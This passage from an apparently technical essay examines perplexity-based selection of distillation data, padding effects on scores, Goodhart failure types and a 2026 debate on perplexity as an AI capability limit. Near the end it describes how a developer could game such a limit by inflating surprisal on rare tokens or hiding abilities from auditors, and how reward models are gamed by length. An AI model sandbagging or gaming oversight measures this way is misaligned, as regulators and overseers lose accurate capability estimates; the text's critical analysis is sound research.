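After removing corrections with a wrong final answer, Zhu and colleagues compute the student's average log-probability over the first eight sentences after the error, and keep the correction with the highest value. With Llama-3.1-8B as the student and about 62,700 training examples, the averages over five maths benchmarks were:

| How they chose the correction | Accuracy |
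|---|---|
| At random among the correct ones | 76.6% |
| Highest average log-probability over the whole correction | 77.3% |
| Highest over the first eight sentences | 79.0% |

With DeepSeek-Math-7B, local scoring beat random choice by a smaller margin, 80.0% to 79.0%. Three repeated runs on a larger training set varied by only about 0.4 points, so local scoring's 1.7-point lead over whole-correction scoring is probably real. Tailoring the teacher's instructions mattered more. When the teacher got the same prompt for every mistake, Llama's average fell to 72.9%, and local scoring beat whole-correction scoring by only 0.5 points.

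Zhu and colleagues explain the benefit by dilution. In 200 examples, the student's log-probability fell from about −0.85 per token to −3.5 where the correction begins, then recovered within about 25 tokens. A long, predictable remainder would hide this brief drop in the average. But the window test fits that explanation only partly:

| Sentences scored | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
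| Accuracy | 77.1% | 76.7% | 79.0% | 78.6% | 78.2% | 77.3% |

Scoring two or four sentences worked no better than scoring the whole correction, though either should have captured most of the useful information if it lay in the first 25 tokens. Perhaps the student also has to be able to carry out the next few steps. The choice of eight sentences may also be partly due to chance, because the same benchmarks were used to compare the windows and to report the final result.

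These results support local scoring, but in an easier setting than a pool of mixed teachers. One teacher writes all the corrections in a single reply and is told to match the student's vocabulary and formatting. Differences in style are therefore small, and plain perplexity also works best under that condition.

### What padding does to each score

None of these experiments added filler to an answer and rescored it, so the examples below use invented numbers. They show how padding changes each score, but not how often real traces would get misleading scores.

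Take a response of 100 tokens with ranks that add up to 300 and a total surprisal of 100 nats. Its RSR is 3.0.

| Version | Sum of ranks | Total surprisal (nats) | RSR | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 100 | 3.00 | 2.72 |
| 100 extra tokens, each rank 1 and 0.1 nats | 400 | 110 | 3.64 | 1.73 |
| 100 extra tokens, each rank 2 and 1.5 nats | 500 | 250 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

Near-certain filler improves perplexity but worsens RSR, so RSR corrects the original fault. An exact repetition adds 1 to the ranks and almost nothing to the surprisal, so RSR penalizes a trace that keeps restating itself, but also one that has to reuse an earlier result.

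The last row shows a different weakness. Filler made of the student's second-choice tokens lowers RSR from 3.0 to 2.0, although it adds no more reasoning than the other kind of filler. Extra text improves the score whenever its own ratio of rank to surprisal is lower than that of the response. If the response starts with an RSR of 3.0, adding the student's first-choice tokens improves the score when their probability is below about 72%. Loose remarks that could continue in several ways, such as "Hmm, maybe I should try another approach", may well contain many such tokens. A teacher that writes many of these remarks could therefore get a good RSR for them as well as for its reasoning.

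Adding short, predictable remarks can improve LALP more than it improves perplexity. Suppose a trace has ten steps of 50 tokens, with an average log-probability of −0.8 each, and the teacher adds ten remarks of five tokens, such as "Let us continue", at −0.1 each. If the splitter treats every remark as a step, LALP rises from −0.80 to −0.45. Perplexity falls only from 2.23 to 2.09, because the remarks make up a small share of the tokens. LALP weights every step equally, which limits the effect of one long-winded passage but gives a short, empty remark as much influence as a full step of reasoning.

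Two things could lessen this. GLM-4.5-Air may attach a short remark to the step beside it, and the remark then only dilutes that step. The remarks also take up places in the window and may push a premise the student needs out of it, which makes the real steps score worse. But the question always stays in the window, so the student can easily predict a restatement of it anywhere in the trace.

The effect of padding on self-aligned perplexity depends on how the student writes, and the ECQA scores give some evidence of this. After a direct example, redundant answers had a higher perplexity than direct ones (5.62 against 4.77). After a redundant example, they had a slightly lower one (4.33 against 4.46). The score would therefore penalise padding for a concise student but favour wordy answers for a wordy student, whose own examples make filler easy to predict. Under the familiarity hypothesis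 this is the right result, because wordy answers are closer to what a wordy student writes, but it doesn't help a developer find the answers that contain more to learn.

Long reasoning traces are likely to make this worse. Ren and colleagues tested only chat models and say their method still needs testing on models that reason at length. Two style examples of 10,000 tokens each would also fill most of a 32,768-token context before the candidate trace begins.

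Zhu and colleagues' score ignores anything after the eighth sentence, so padding at the end of a correction has no effect. Padding at the start raises the average both by adding easy sentences and by pushing harder ones past the cutoff.

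## Comparison with other measures that fail when they are optimised

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Choosing responses by perplexity looks like an example, since low perplexity correlates moderately with usefulness until developers start picking the responses that score best. But the law covers several kinds of failure with different remedies, and some of them cannot happen when a developer chooses among finished responses.

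### Four ways for a proxy to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures.

The regressional kind needs only an imperfect proxy. If a score is partly usefulness and partly noise, the response with the best score probably also had lucky noise. Suppose that score and usefulness are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, and that a developer keeps the best-scoring response to each question. The table shows how far that response lies above the average of its pool, in standard deviations:

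| Candidates per question | Lead in score | Lead in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 33 | 2.08 | 0.62 |

Perplexity selection fits this description. Most of the apparent advantage is noise, and going from 16 candidates to 33 adds little. But as long as the correlation is positive, the chosen response is still better on average than a random one. Regression alone therefore can't explain a selected set that trains a worse student than a random set. That happened with one of Yang and colleagues' five students and with the larger of Just and colleagues' students, although both gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

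In an extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Perplexity can also fail this way in principle, because the text with the lowest perplexity is a repeating loop. Choosing from a pool of correct responses rarely goes that far. In Just and colleagues' single-teacher pools, students trained on the most probable third still did better than those trained on the middle third, so the relation had not yet reversed. There may be a reversal among long traces in Yang and colleagues' results, but only two teachers lie past the peak.

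A causal failure occurs when someone changes the proxy directly without improving the goal. Teachers that skip intermediate steps write responses with high perplexity, and students probably learn less from them because the steps are missing. Padding such a response lowers its perplexity without restoring the steps. This failure arises only when a developer rewrites the responses or changes the teacher's prompt to get better scores, because selecting among existing responses doesn't change them. Wu and colleagues' rephrased Python solutions are close to a test of this failure. They had much lower perplexity than the originals but trained the student less well on the Python task, perhaps because of errors in the rephrasing.

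The adversarial kind requires a second party with its own goal. Choosing the trace with the lowest perplexity out of 33 optimises the score, but the teachers wrote those traces before anyone scored them and were not rewarded for a low score. A company that sold training data at a price tied to the student's perplexity would have a motive to add restatements. Training a teacher with low student perplexity as its reward could produce the same padding without any intent to deceive, because each update would favour whatever lowered the score. Prompting a teacher to pad is a weaker method. Ren and colleagues' prompt for redundant answers produced lower perplexity than direct answers but not lower than ordinary step-by-step ones, so the teacher would still have to find filler that lowers perplexity enough.

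### Reward models and judges

Length has caused similar trouble for reward models. Developers train these models on human comparisons of answers to predict which answers people prefer, then use the predicted preference as a proxy when training a language model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in three settings that most of the increase in reward during training came from longer answers. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. They tried several ways to counter the effect and traced most of it to the reward models, which had learned to favour longer answers from the preference data.

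This goes further than the perplexity experiments, because the language model changes its writing in response to the reward. A teacher trained to lower a student's perplexity would probably behave similarly.

Correcting for length can help when a model is used as a judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a statistical model of how the judge's preference depends on the difference in length between two answers, then used it to estimate the preference for answers of equal length. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of chatbots and a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The same correction removed most of GRAPE's gain in one test.

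LLM judges also favour predictable text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) investigated why models rate their own answers highly. They found that judges gave low-perplexity answers higher ratings than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. The judge's rating is used as a proxy for human opinion, but it is affected by a surface feature, how predictable the answer is to that judge.

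Predictability is harder to correct for than length, because a clear and correct answer may also be easy to predict. Correcting for everything that correlates with low perplexity could therefore remove some of the quality too. When training responses are selected by perplexity, the bias can also affect evaluation, because a judge that resembles the final student may reward the same predictable style. Checking answers with a script avoids this problem where the task allows it.

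### A more accurate model with worse perplexity

Researchers also use perplexity to compare models, and it can mislead there even without padding or optimisation. Veličković and colleagues show this with a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is always equally confident. If its accuracy is *a* and it gives its chosen answer a probability of *c*, then

$$\ln \text{PPL} = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

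The first term is the cost of the correct answers and the second the cost of the wrong ones. The following cases apply the formula:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 50% | 60% | 2.04 |
| Accurate but overconfident | 70% | 90% | 2.15 |
| Same answers, less confident | 70% | 70% | 1.84 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |

The overconfident model answers 20 more questions per hundred correctly than the hesitant one, but its perplexity is worse than both the hesitant model's and a coin flip's. Each wrong answer adds 2.30 nats to its total loss, and each right answer adds 0.11. To match the hesitant model's perplexity, it would need an accuracy of 72.3% at 90% confidence, or 84.7% at 99% confidence.

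Perplexity can also improve when accuracy falls. A model that is right 90% of the time with 60% confidence has a perplexity of 1.74. If its confidence rises to 80% while its accuracy falls to 77%, its perplexity improves to 1.72.

These examples involve no averaging over a long text, since each question has a single output. Veličković and colleagues make this point against earlier work that attributed perplexity's failures on long texts entirely to averaging. They agree that averaging can hide errors but argue that the logarithm causes a separate problem.

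Real models don't have one fixed confidence level, so the researchers also tested a small transformer on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of these lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so copies with lower perplexity were usually more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate copy on these strings had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

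Parity is unusually hard for transformers to extend to longer inputs, so a reversal this complete may be rare, although its cause, text unlike the training data, is common.

The same asymmetry affects the choice of training responses. A token to which the student gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6 nats to a response's total loss, as much as about 44 tokens at 90%. If the student is confidently wrong about a step, a response that corrects the step incurs this penalty, while one that avoids the subject does not. Selecting for low perplexity can therefore count against a response at the point where the student has most to learn. In a long response, averaging over the tokens may make the penalty too small to matter, but in a short one it can decide the ranking.

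### The dispute over perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki considers pretraining the main source of a model's intelligence, which other techniques then harness. He argues that new and surprising abilities mostly come from better prediction, so a measure of prediction should give some warning of them, even when nobody knows which abilities to test for.

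OpenAI published scores for its own models at the same time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes 13 models since GPT-3.5, each scored on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase before any later training. Log-perplexity, the average surprisal, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki also proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better.

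On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman included this measure in a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". It argues that the rules must be shared because a cautious company otherwise falls behind, and says this happened to it when it paused work on its most capable models in September. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit or who would enforce it.

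Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), explains them with figures.

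The first is that the measure misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. This reversal has a different cause from the one in the parity experiment, because here the loss describes each model before reinforcement learning and the capability score describes it afterwards.

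Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game, because a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. It would then stay under the limit while giving up almost nothing. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

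### How a company could raise its perplexity

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming. A very capable model could do without the letter Z, but if it gave Z zero probability, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that, so a company would need a subtler method. Suppose a token makes up 0.1% of the test text, and the company trains the model to give it 50 nats more surprisal than before. If nothing else changes, log-perplexity rises by 0.05, which cancels about four months of progress at the 2026 rate.

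The proposed remedy is for auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company has hidden. Even then, Larsen and colleagues doubt that everyone would agree on what counts as gaming. A company might have good reasons to change how it splits text into tokens, or to train for something other than predicting the next token.

They still favour a limit, arguing that a number is harder to fudge than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and that the industry could amend the rule when it noticed blatant gaming. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then make a sudden leap when it was lifted. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic raises this problem too.

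Manheim, who co-wrote the taxonomy of Goodhart's law, thinks the perplexity of a pretrained model is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivially easy (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also thinks any limit on pretraining alone is insufficient.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast over time as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies might also put more effort into later training once pretraining was capped, which would reduce the limit's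 effect further.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Kaplan makes a strong case against using perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki proposed using it as one measure among several, and Kaplan's case against that is weaker.

### Where the comparison with training data ends

Both uses of perplexity divide by the number of tokens, which can distort the result. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models give a text the same total surprisal, 100 nats. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their perplexities are 2.72 and 2.16, although they predict the text equally well. This is also dilution, but it is easier to correct, because the text is identical and dividing by the number of characters puts both models on the same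 scale. The same correction would not fix most of the problem for training responses, because padding adds characters as well as tokens.

Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' training data and methods also affect their scores, which makes it hard to compare companies. For now, he would rely mainly on the trend within one company's models. A developer who ranks responses for one student avoids this problem because the same model scores every response.

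Using perplexity to compare models differs from using it to choose training data mainly because the text stays fixed, so nobody can lower the score by adding filler. When a developer chooses training data, the student model stays fixed and the text changes, so filler can lower the score. Evidence that perplexity tracks progress between models therefore doesn't support using low-perplexity responses as training data, and the failures of data selection don't count against OpenAI's use of perplexity to compare models.

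The incentives are also opposite. A company under a capability limit would gain from a higher perplexity, which it could get by making its model predict a few tokens badly, while a data seller paid for familiar responses would gain from a lower one, which it could get by padding them. Most developers who select training data don't have to deal with such manipulation, because they choose among responses that nobody wrote to influence the score. Their main problems are noise and teacher models whose usual style happens to lower perplexity. Fine-tuning a small student model and testing it can reveal both.
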